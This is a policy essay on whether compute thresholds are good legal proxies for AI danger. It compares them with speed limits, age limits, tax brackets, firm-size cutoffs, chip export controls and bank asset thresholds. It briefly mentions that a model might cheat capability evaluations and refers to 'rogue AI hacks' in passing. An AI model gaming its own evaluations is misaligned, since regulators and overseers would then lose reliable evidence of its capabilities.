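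A developer can avoid a compute threshold by training more efficiently. If the state instead ranks laboratories by how fast they advance, a laboratory can leave the top five only by being overtaken or by slowing down, which is what the bill's supporters want. This depends on how the state measures speed. If it counted product releases, for instance, a company could keep its best models for internal use and look slow.

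The main drawback is that a company can't calculate its own position. The sixth-ranked laboratory could move into the top five because a rival had a bad year, and it might not know, since the relevant figures are often trade secrets. Most developers would not have to worry, because a startup whose model has 8 billion parameters knows it is not in the top five. The uncertainty would affect perhaps ten companies that can afford lawyers. Holmes's problem also remains, because the fifth and sixth laboratories may hardly differ.

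A relative line, such as a law that covers only the top five companies, makes sense when the danger comes from being ahead of other models, as with abilities that no model has had before. It works less well for dangers that don't depend on rank, such as help with biological weapons. If ten companies had models that could give such help, the law would miss half of them, and if none did, it would still cover five.

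The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. But the Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, as the think tank Center for Data Innovation notes, so a fixed number fits the definition badly. When the leading models use a hundred times as much compute, a new model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations probably doesn't match them, and its developer has a good argument for leaving the top tier. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, these rebuttals, which the Act describes as exceptional, could become common.

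### A slope in place of a cliff

In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the law professor Adam Kolber asks why a tiny difference in conduct should make a huge difference in the legal consequences. A driver who was slightly careless may owe millions of dollars in damages, while one who was slightly more careful owes nothing. Kolber calls such a law bumpy. In a smooth law, the consequences change gradually with the facts.

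Both rules and standards can have a cliff, a point where legal consequences jump suddenly. The duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard with a cliff, because a driver who falls just short of reasonable care is liable for all the harm caused. An income tax can be a precise rule without a cliff, because the tax owed can rise gradually with income. People who call the threshold of 10^26 operations arbitrary are often objecting to the cliff, which a legislature can remove while keeping the number.

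Suppose a law required one day of outside testing for every 10^24 operations above 10^26. A model at 1.02 × 10^26 would need 2 days, one at 2 × 10^26 would need 100, and one at 10^27 would need 900, or a month's work for a team of thirty. If the law instead required 100 days for every model above 10^26, the developer of the first model could avoid testing entirely by cutting its training run by 2 percent. Under the graduated rule, the same cut would save only two days, so the developer would have little reason to make it.

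A few existing laws increase a burden gradually with a company's size. The EU's maximum fine for AI developers is €15 million until a company's turnover reaches €500 million, and is 3 percent of turnover above that. The Digital Services Act charges very large platforms a supervisory fee that depends partly on how many users they have. Most AI laws instead use steps, such as the EU's thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 operations, which replace one large jump in obligations with smaller ones.

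Governor Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) after he vetoed SB 1047. The report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to design each one around what it should achieve. A legislature that followed this advice could apply a cheap duty, such as reporting incidents, at a much lower threshold than an expensive one, such as outside assessment.

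Some duties can't be imposed by degrees. A regulator either approves a release or doesn't, although it could approve one for a limited number of users. A slope also makes measurement matter at every level of compute, not only near the threshold. Under SB 53, a developer that used 5 × 10^26 operations has no reason to care whether another 10^25 spent on synthetic data counts, because it is far above the threshold either way. Under the testing rule above, counting those operations would add ten days of testing. And a slope doesn't fix a poor proxy. The useless model from a failed run at 5 × 10^26 operations would still need 400 days of testing.

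### Principles first and rules later

A law can also begin with judgment and add numbers later, as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends. At first, the law would require developers to follow broad principles, for example that their systems should be safe and secure. Regulators would closely supervise developers' compliance and urgently build up their own expertise. As they learned which practices worked, they would probably turn more of the principles into specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol.

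The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. If regulators already knew which tests to require, they would have little reason to start with principles, because rules are cheaper to enforce and give developers more certainty.

California has adopted part of this plan. SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad policy and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. The reports SB 53 requires are supposed to supply the evidence for better rules. The EU's AI Act states developers' duties broadly, and codes of practice set out specific measures developers can take to meet them.

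This approach is weakest before specific rules replace the principles. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because OpenAI was interpreting its own broad commitments. Under the close supervision that Schuett and colleagues want, the question of what those commitments meant would have gone to a regulator. If a state adopts the principles without hiring the supervisors, it gets the uncertainty of a standard while developers keep the discretion to interpret it. Developers may also come to like that discretion and resist the change to rules.

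Their plan concerns what developers have to do. The opposite direction may be better for deciding which developers a law covers. Computing operations can be counted now, while good tests of dangerous capabilities are still rare, so a law can start with a compute threshold and rely more on tests as they improve. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and update it over time.

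### If prediction became cheap

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue that the choice between rules and standards is temporary. Lawmakers face it, they say, only because it is hard to work out the right answer for every situation in advance and tell people what it is. Once prediction and communication became easy, the legislature would state a goal, and machines would turn it into "microdirectives", which are precise commands for each situation.

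For speeding, the legislature might set the balance between safety and travel time. A computer would then use the weather, the traffic and the driver's record to calculate a limit, such as 58 mph, and show it on the dashboard. The driver would get a number as clear as the one on a road sign, but it would fit the conditions as well as a good judge's decision would.

For AI, the equivalent would be a system that examined a planned training run and showed the developer which safeguards the run needed. This would work only if model evaluations could predict what a model could do before training, or at least before anyone used it. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this is always possible even during training, because they think some capabilities may be "fundamentally indeterminate" at that stage. The evaluations would also have to be cheap enough for a startup and hard for a developer or a model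 to cheat.

The hardest step is predicting harm from a model's abilities. A traffic computer could learn from millions of trips and crashes, but AI regulators have no comparable record of accidents. Better AI could make tests of those abilities much cheaper without providing that record.

Someone would also have to choose the goal. The traffic computer can't display 58 mph until a legislature has decided how many minutes of saved travel time justify a given risk of death, and an AI regulator would similarly have to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept for a useful model. Casey and Niblett leave that choice to lawmakers, and critics could call the lawmakers' choice arbitrary too.

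### Whether exceptions defeat the purpose

Until prediction is that good, these designs face a common objection. Lawmakers choose a number because it is easy to apply and its results are predictable. If they then let people argue about it, they seem to lose both advantages, as Schauer's restaurant owner would if he assessed every dog at the door.

How much work judgment adds to a numerical threshold depends on how many cases are contested. In *Transformer*'s example, only ten of 2,000 new models a year were above the line. Even if the developers of all ten contested their classification and the regulator evaluated each model in full, it would not have to evaluate the other 1,990, so a threshold with a right of rebuttal still avoids most of the work. A power to designate models below the line is harder to limit, because a regulator that used it seriously would have to monitor those 1,990 as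 well.

The loss of certainty also differs between developers. A developer with a model at 8 × 10^24 operations knows that it is not a frontier developer in California, but in Europe it can't be quite sure that its model is outside the top tier, particularly if the model is popular with businesses. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 operations in Europe knows that the model stays in the top tier by default, so it faces uncertainty only if it contests that classification.

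The objection is strongest for small developers. ByteDance could pay for a court case, but a small company just above a compute threshold may find it cheaper to comply than to prove that its model is harmless. Rebuttal would then be least useful in the cases that most concern critics such as Sacks. A revenue condition protects that company without requiring it to prove anything, so lawmakers who mainly want to spare small firms should add one and keep individual judgment for cases that no number handles well.

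Exceptions also become easier to predict when officials explain them. The Digital Markets Act requires the Commission to publish its decisions on gatekeepers, so another email provider can read why it decided that Gmail was not an important gateway. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a public list of the models in the top tier, but it doesn't require the Commission to publish its reasons for exempting a model from that tier.

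## How well compute tracks danger, compared with speed, age and income

The more often a numerical threshold misjudges danger, the more the law must rely on exceptions and official judgment. Hooker thinks training compute is a poor guide to risk, while Heim and Koessler think it is good enough to decide which developers must run tests. They disagree mostly about facts, and older legal thresholds give some idea of how good a proxy needs to be. Bommasani and colleagues observe that setting any threshold means favoring what officials can measure, even where they cannot fully measure the risk itself. How much this matters depends on how closely the measure tracks the risk, how long it continues to do so, and how much legal requirements change at the threshold.

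### Speed

Speed limits have the best evidence behind them. In 2004 the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson published his *power model*, which drew on what happened when Sweden changed its speed limits:

crashes after ÷ crashes before = (average speed after ÷ average speed before)^k

The exponent k depends on how serious the crashes are. Nilsson used 2 for crashes that injure someone and 4 for crashes that kill someone. Five years later Rune Elvik, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, checked the model against 526 estimates from 115 studies. On rural roads and freeways, he found an exponent of 1.6 for injury crashes and 4.6 for the number of people killed. In towns the exponents were 1.2 and 3.0, though the estimate of 3.0 was very uncertain.

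Suppose the average speed on a highway falls from 65 mph to 60. With Elvik's rural exponents:

injury crashes: (60 ÷ 65)^1.6 ≈ 0.88

deaths: (60 ÷ 65)^4.6 ≈ 0.69

An 8 percent cut in speed therefore prevents about 12 percent of the injury crashes and 31 percent of the deaths.

These figures are for average speeds, but the police stop individual drivers. In a 1997 study in Adelaide, Craig Kloeden and colleagues estimated how fast 151 cars had been going before crashes that hurt someone, and compared those speeds with the speeds of 604 cars passing the same places under similar conditions. In 60 km/h zones, the risk of such a crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit.

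Even so, speed is a poor predictor of how any one trip will end. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, so a driver with ten times the usual risk will almost always get home safely. If over-inclusion meant fining people who would not have hurt anyone, nearly every speeding ticket would be an example of it, even though a proxy like speed can be very useful for preventing deaths.

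The relation between speed and danger also changes over time. Americans suffered about 5 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1960 and 1.1 in 2019, a halving roughly every 27 years, because of seat belts, better cars and better emergency medicine, among other things. A limit that was right in 1960 may be too strict now, but the change was slow enough to give lawmakers decades to notice it.

Danger rises gradually with speed, with no jump at 65 mph, and in most places the legal consequences also start small. A driver going 66 faces a small fine, if any, and faster drivers usually pay more.

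### Age

Age is a weaker proxy. In a study published in 2019, Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. On tasks that people can do calmly, such as remembering and reasoning, the average participant reached adult levels at about 16. Self-restraint and resistance to risky impulses were still developing after 18. A legislature could use these findings to defend a voting age of 16 and a drinking age of 21, since people usually vote after some thought and often drink with excited friends. But the findings are averages, and age is a poor guide to whether a particular 19-year-old is sensible.

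The economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin used the American drinking age as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (2009). People a month short of 21 are nearly the same as people a month past it, except that the older group can legally buy alcohol. Carpenter and Dobkin plotted drinking and deaths against exact age, fitted a curve on each side of the 21st birthday and measured the gap between the two curves. The number of days people drank rose by 21 percent at that birthday. Deaths rose by 9 percent, from roughly 95 to 103 per 100,000 people a year, mainly because of car crashes, suicides and deaths directly related to alcohol.

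The drinking age itself created this jump in deaths. If people suddenly became more mature at 21, the two groups would differ in more than access to alcohol, and the comparison would not work. So the study is good evidence that the drinking age saves the lives of some 20-year-olds, but it does not show that 21 is a better cutoff than 20 or 22. If every state raised the drinking age to 22, the jump in deaths might move there too.

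The drinking age is a cliff, since a person gains the full right to buy alcohol overnight. It is easier to tolerate than most cliffs because a mature 20-year-old has to wait at most a year. People also cannot change their age to gain a right or avoid a duty, whereas a developer can change how it trains a model in response to a compute threshold.

### Income

Tax brackets are the weakest of the usual comparisons to compute thresholds. Lawmakers who tax income want people to pay according to their means, and income comes close to measuring those means directly. It misses things such as savings and medical bills, but it is clear without a study that people with higher incomes can generally pay more.

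The bracket is not a cliff either. In 2026 a single American's federal tax rate rises from 12 to 22 percent at $50,400 of taxable income. Somebody with exactly that much owes $5,800. With one dollar more:

as a change of rate: $5,800 + 22% of $1 = $5,800.22

as a cliff: 22% of $50,401 = $11,088.22

The law works the first way, so the extra dollar costs 22 cents. Under the second, it would cost more than $5,000, and people would care a great deal whether the line was at $50,400 or $50,500.

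Income can also trigger a cliff, as a firm's size often does. From 2014 to 2020, an American household that earned slightly more than four times the official poverty level lost its entire federal subsidy for health insurance. That rule is a better comparison for SB 53, because a developer that crosses SB 53's threshold takes on the full duty to publish a transparency report.

### What more training compute buys

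A model trained with more compute can usually do more, and a model that can do more can help someone do more harm. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first of these claims.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues measured how *pretraining loss* falls as developers use more compute. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. When the researchers chose the size of the model and the amount of data well, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. For a tenfold increase in compute:

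10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89

Loss therefore falls by about 11 percent. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) treats this predictability as a reason to accept compute as a proxy for capability.

The curve is much flatter than the one for speed. An 8 percent increase in compute lowers loss by less than half of one percent. Small falls in loss can still come with large gains in ability, but the formula can't be used to predict which abilities will appear, or when. After OpenAI published loss figures for its models in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would come at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

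A large difference in training compute is a good guide to which of two models is more capable. Nobody expects a startup's model trained with 7 × 10^23 operations to match a leading model from the same year that took several hundred times as many. When the difference is a factor of about ten or less, the model trained with more compute can easily be the less capable one. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in April. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, OpenAI reported 38 percent for GPT-4.5 and 69 percent for o3. CSIS counted GPT-4.5, but not o3, among the three models above 10^26 operations, although o3 may be missing only because Epoch AI had no estimate for it.

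A strong correlation across several years can also make compute look like a better predictor than it is. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tried to predict benchmark scores from training compute and, separately, from release date alone. Release date can work as a predictor because developers use more compute and find better methods every year. A chart of ability against compute therefore attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. The useful comparison for a legal threshold is between models released at about the same time, but much less evidence of that kind has been published.

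### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Ball's argument from cost depends on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. According to the estimates above, it halves every nine to sixteen months.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold, or a halving every 13 months.

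The experiment used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the savings may differ for large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their experiments on small models and results from other papers accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest seemed to come from methods that help large models far more than small ones. This somewhat strengthens the case for a high threshold, because it suggests that small developers gain less than the leaders do from the progress Ball describes.

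AI progress seems to have sped up since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by models that reason at length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

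OpenAI's published loss figures show an even sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss falls about as much in five months as it previously did in three years.

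The figures come from a small set of OpenAI's own code and combine the effects of better methods and larger training runs, so they don't establish a sevenfold speed-up in efficiency. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the curve is steep partly because it had been unusually flat. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how much compute went into each model.

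Even the slower estimates, with halving times of nine to sixteen months, are fast for a legal proxy. Road deaths per mile took about 27 years to halve, which is twenty to thirty-six times as long. As cars became safer, old speed limits became stricter than they needed to be, whereas an unchanged compute threshold lets through increasingly capable models.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

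After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly finds that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

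At the start of 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws assumed a link between pretraining scale and capability just as companies were turning to other methods. He was right about the other methods, but pretraining did not remain stalled. OpenAI's loss figures began to improve quickly again in 2026.

California and the EU both count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but these may add very little to the total. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong post, judged that the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had almost reached the scale of its pretraining. Even if the two were equal, the total would only double. A model pretrained with 4 × 10^25 operations would end up at 8 × 10^25, still below California's threshold, and it might be far more capable than one would expect from its pretraining.

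Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, along with other measurements. This would fix one weakness of compute, because a developer that trains more efficiently gets a lower loss and so can't use that efficiency to stay under the limit. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which compute does capture. As Lorica notes, a company at its limit could therefore put more effort into that stage. Loss is also hard to compare between companies that train on different data and divide text into tokens differently.

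Users can also get better results from a finished model by using more computation when they run it, such as by letting it reason for longer or having it try a problem a hundred times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no legal regime that imposes a duty based on this kind of compute. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that compensates with more computation at run time.

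*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* offers a rough formula that counts both:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute)

If the weights a and b are equal, ten times the run-time compute makes up for a tenth of the training compute. If b is half of a, it takes a hundred times the run-time compute. The formula would be awkward to put in a statute, because users choose how much run-time compute to use after the model is released. Someone who wants to misuse a small model by adding run-time compute also has to pay for it on every attempt, while the developer of a larger model pays for its training once.

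Finally, a developer can start from somebody else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, can produce comparable abilities with much less compute. As with fine-tuning, the new model's danger then depends heavily on operations that another company may have paid for.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

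AI companies usually keep their compute totals secret, so arguments about where frontier models fall relative to compute thresholds have mostly relied on outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models had pushed the frontier of what AI can do, and some were well below that threshold. He added that compute tracked the movement of the frontier less accurately than people expected, because many recent gains had come from better algorithms.

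This clearly shows how California's law could be under-inclusive. The law requires a transparency report only for models above the compute threshold, so Anthropic could release a model that leads the world in some ability without having to publish a report.

The disclosure fits what little the company had said before. In a 2025 note to the writer Ethan Mollick, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that its model Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

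McCandlish did not give a figure for any single model, however, and "most" leaves room for the largest ones to be above the 10^26 line. In a LessWrong discussion of the statement, started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that it is consistent with higher totals for the biggest models, such as Mythos and Fable. An earlier outside estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* put one 2026 model, probably Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If that is even roughly right, the line still catches Anthropic's most powerful models and misses the tier below them, which would make it much less of a failure than McCandlish's statement suggests.

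According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. It is less clear how he treated synthetic data, or a smaller model that learned from a larger one. Nesov guesses that one of the Opus models, Anthropic's tier below Mythos and Fable, may be partly distilled from Mythos 5. If so, its total could be low only because Anthropic had already used far more compute on the larger model.

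The figure also covers only the training of released models. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Some of that goes to serving customers, but some goes to experiments and unreleased models. Better algorithms come partly from such experiments, so a low total for the final training run doesn't mean that a small company could have produced the same model.

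McCandlish can't see other companies' figures, though he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. He has some reason to stress the weakness of a 10^26 line, since his company has been recommending 10^25. But the lower line would cover more of Anthropic's own models, and he acknowledged that publishing the figures helps competitors, so self-interest alone seems unlikely to explain his statement.

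One of his examples is doubtful. According to the Chinese report, he blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face hack outside the law. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state thought the hack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, which may not be the compute threshold. Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death or injury, so the law might not have required a report of a hack that hurt nobody, however much compute the models had used.

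### A difference of degree

| Line | What it stands for | How closely the two are related | How fast the relation changes | What happens at the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Danger to life | Closely: deaths rise with roughly the fourth or fifth power of average speed on rural roads | Deaths per mile halved about every 27 years | A small fine that grows with the excess |
| Drinking age | Mature judgment | Fairly well on average, poorly for individuals | Very slowly | A cliff, but everyone crosses it |
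| Tax bracket | Ability to pay | Very closely | With inflation, which governments measure and adjust for | A change of rate |
| Compute threshold | Ability to help cause a catastrophe | Well across hundredfold differences, poorly within about tenfold; the step from ability to harm is mostly unmeasured | The compute needed for an ability halves in roughly 9 to 16 months | A cliff for most duties |

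Compute tracks danger about as closely as other legal proxies track what they stand for. It separates a frontier model from a startup's small one at least as reliably as age separates the mature from the immature. But it can't reliably rank two frontier models by danger, and because the European and Californian thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, many models between them will be hard to distinguish from models just outside that range. Compute is also a far less stable proxy than speed, age or income.

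Compute has no accident record behind it, but some older lines also guard against events that have hardly ever happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency classes uranium as highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235, and it did not base that figure on a record of terrorist nuclear attacks. Physicists can calculate how much material a bomb would need at each level of enrichment, and the answer stays the same from year to year. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* compares compute with enrichment, partly because a small number of suppliers control the means of producing each. But nobody can calculate how many operations it takes to make a model dangerous, and the number keeps falling, so the comparison fails on the point that matters most for a legal line.

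Compute therefore differs from the other proxies only in degree, but the difference is large enough to matter. Hooker is right that the relation between compute and danger is uncertain and changes quickly. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that compute is useless to a regulator, at least for picking out a small group of models to examine.

Experts have not settled the question either. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a split among researchers: some favor compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. More essays are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, but a fairly simple study could.

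Suppose sixty developers each disclosed the compute used to develop one model, with all the models released in the same year and all the compute counted in the same way. Independent testers could then give every model the same tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, with the same budget for run-time compute. Suppose twelve proved dangerous. If a threshold of 10^26 caught only four of the twelve, but a threshold of 10^25 caught eleven and few harmless models, then compute would be the right measure and the legislature would have set the threshold too high. If no threshold could catch most of the dangerous models without also catching most of the harmless ones, compute would be the wrong measure. Repeating the study a year later would show how far the best threshold had moved and whether it still separated dangerous models from harmless ones as well as before.

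The disclosures are the hardest part to get. Companies may not keep an exact count of the operations they use, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, and it promises outside evaluators access to internal data. This would help show how much research went into a model whose final training run used little compute, but testing the threshold also requires the total compute for each model, including those nobody considers dangerous.

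## What happens to numerical lines once they are law

A compute threshold that covers the right models when a legislature enacts it can still fail later, because companies adjust to it and technology changes. Older thresholds have faced both problems over decades, and their history suggests that it also matters a good deal who can change the number.

### Crowding just below a line

Most countries have more small firms than large ones, so a chart of the number of firms at each size normally slopes smoothly downward. If a law places duties on every firm with 50 or more employees, and some firms stop hiring to avoid those duties, the chart will have a hump just below 50 and a dip just above. Economists call this *bunching*. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the parts of the chart far from 50 and use it to estimate how many firms there would have been at each size without the law. If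 the curve predicts 100 firms with 49 employees and there are 160, the law has probably kept about 60 of them from growing.

The hump also indicates roughly what the duties cost. A firm that stops at 49 workers when it could profitably employ 53 must expect the duties to cost more than the profit from four more workers. If no firm that would have employed 70 stops at 49, the duties must cost less than the profit from 21 more workers.

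In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied a French legal threshold of 50 employees. A firm that reached it had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow a stricter procedure for large layoffs. In records of all French firms between 1995 and 2007, they found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

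They combined these figures with a model in which better managers run larger firms, so that a firm's size without the law would indicate how productive it was. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor and reduced welfare by 3.4 percent of GDP. More than half of that loss arises because French wages are slow to fall, so when workers become more expensive, firms hire fewer of them and some stay unemployed. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3 percent of GDP.

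Some of the French companies in the hump at 49 employees may actually be larger. In a 2022 policy brief, Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared the headcounts that firms declared with payroll data and concluded that under-reporting explained much of the crowding. If so, the line did less damage to the economy than the chart suggests, but it was also easier to evade.

American companies do something similar with a financial measure. A listed company's *public float* is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, and several disclosure and governance rules start to apply when the float passes a fixed amount. At $75 million, for instance, many companies have to pay an auditor to check their internal financial controls. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found crowding below several such lines introduced between 1992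 and 2012. From the amount of crowding, they estimated that the rules cost the median listed company about 4 percent of its market value. A company near the line can avoid the rules without shrinking its business by leaving more shares with insiders, which reduces its float.

These studies suggest that more developers will stay below a compute threshold when crossing it is more burdensome. Few would stop a training run early to avoid SB 53's short transparency report, but some might to avoid waiting months for a license. The prediction will be hard to test because there are few models to count and their compute is uncertain. The French data covered thousands of firms, whereas CSIS found about eighteen models above 10^25 operations and had to rely on outside estimates of their compute.

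The French case differs from the one in Ball's argument from cost. A French firm that really stays at 49 employees forgoes the output of the people it would have hired, whereas a developer that halves the compute it needs, say from 1.6 × 10^26 operations to 8 × 10^25, gives up nothing. The economy loses less than in France, but the law is weakened more, because the model that escapes it is as capable as before. There may not even be a hump just below California's line, since 8 × 10^25 is well below it. Nobody could tell from a chart whether the developer was avoiding the law or just cutting its costs.

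### Chips and missiles designed around a definition

Some avoidance is easy to recognize. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computation and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

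Commerce issued a new rule in October 2023 that covered both. This first correction took a year, which was quick for a government. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI about legal proxies that stop serving their purpose, the department waived the usual 30-day wait so the rule could take effect in less than a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

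The same article describes a line drawn in words rather than numbers that lasted much longer. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing an orbit, so it was never technically in orbit. The two countries did not agree to a ban on such missiles until 1979.

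Commerce could close its gap quickly because it had written the rule itself, while the treaty could be improved only if both sides agreed. A compute threshold in a statute is harder to correct than an agency rule but easier than a treaty, since the legislature can act alone but has to pass another law.

### How numbers and words go out of date

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is a limit on exports of powerful computers, which the United States wanted to keep from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, it had to keep raising the figure:

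| Year | Limit, in millions of theoretical operations per second |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The last figure is about 436 times the first, so the limit doubled roughly once a year. Officials were fairly good at revising it, yet the controls still failed. By the late 1990s a buyer could link many ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The original problem was that the limit went out of date, but now the performance of a single machine had become a poor proxy for the computing power a buyer could obtain, and changing the limit could not fix that. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

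Compute thresholds could go the same way if developers get more of a model's ability from computation at run time. But training compute still separates the largest models from small ones, whereas the speed of a single machine had almost stopped mattering.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats compute thresholds with caution for these reasons, but accepts that some such threshold is almost certainly needed. As an example of falling costs, it cites a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train to 93 percent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A threshold based on the cost or compute needed in 2017 would have missed nearly everyone who could build the same classifier four years later.

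Definitions in words don't necessarily last longer than numerical ones. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which added royalties to the price of digital recorders. Legislators expected digital tape to become the standard way to copy music at home, and their definition left out recordings stored on computer drives. A federal appeals court later held that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from a computer. The court acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the law.

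Nevada had the opposite problem in 2011, when it passed the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle accidentally included new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and legislators had to replace the definition. Neither law relied on a number, but both failed because the drafters misunderstood the technology or guessed wrong about where it was going. Someone writing a capability threshold can make the same mistakes.

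### The fifty-billion-dollar bank

Legislators can also make a line worse by revising it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter rules, including on liquidity and stress tests, to banking companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Midsize banks complained that this treated them like Wall Street giants. In 2015 Greg Becker, who ran Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate to raise the line, arguing that banks like his did not pose a risk to the financial system.

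In May 2018, Congress raised the Dodd-Frank Act's asset threshold for stricter bank regulation from $50 billion to $250 billion. Prices had risen about 15 percent since 2010, so adjusting for inflation would have raised the threshold to about $58 billion. The rest of the increase reflected a different view of which banks were dangerous. Congress also let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 the Fed chose fairly light ones for most of them.

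Silicon Valley Bank had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Its assets were still below the threshold Congress set in 2018.

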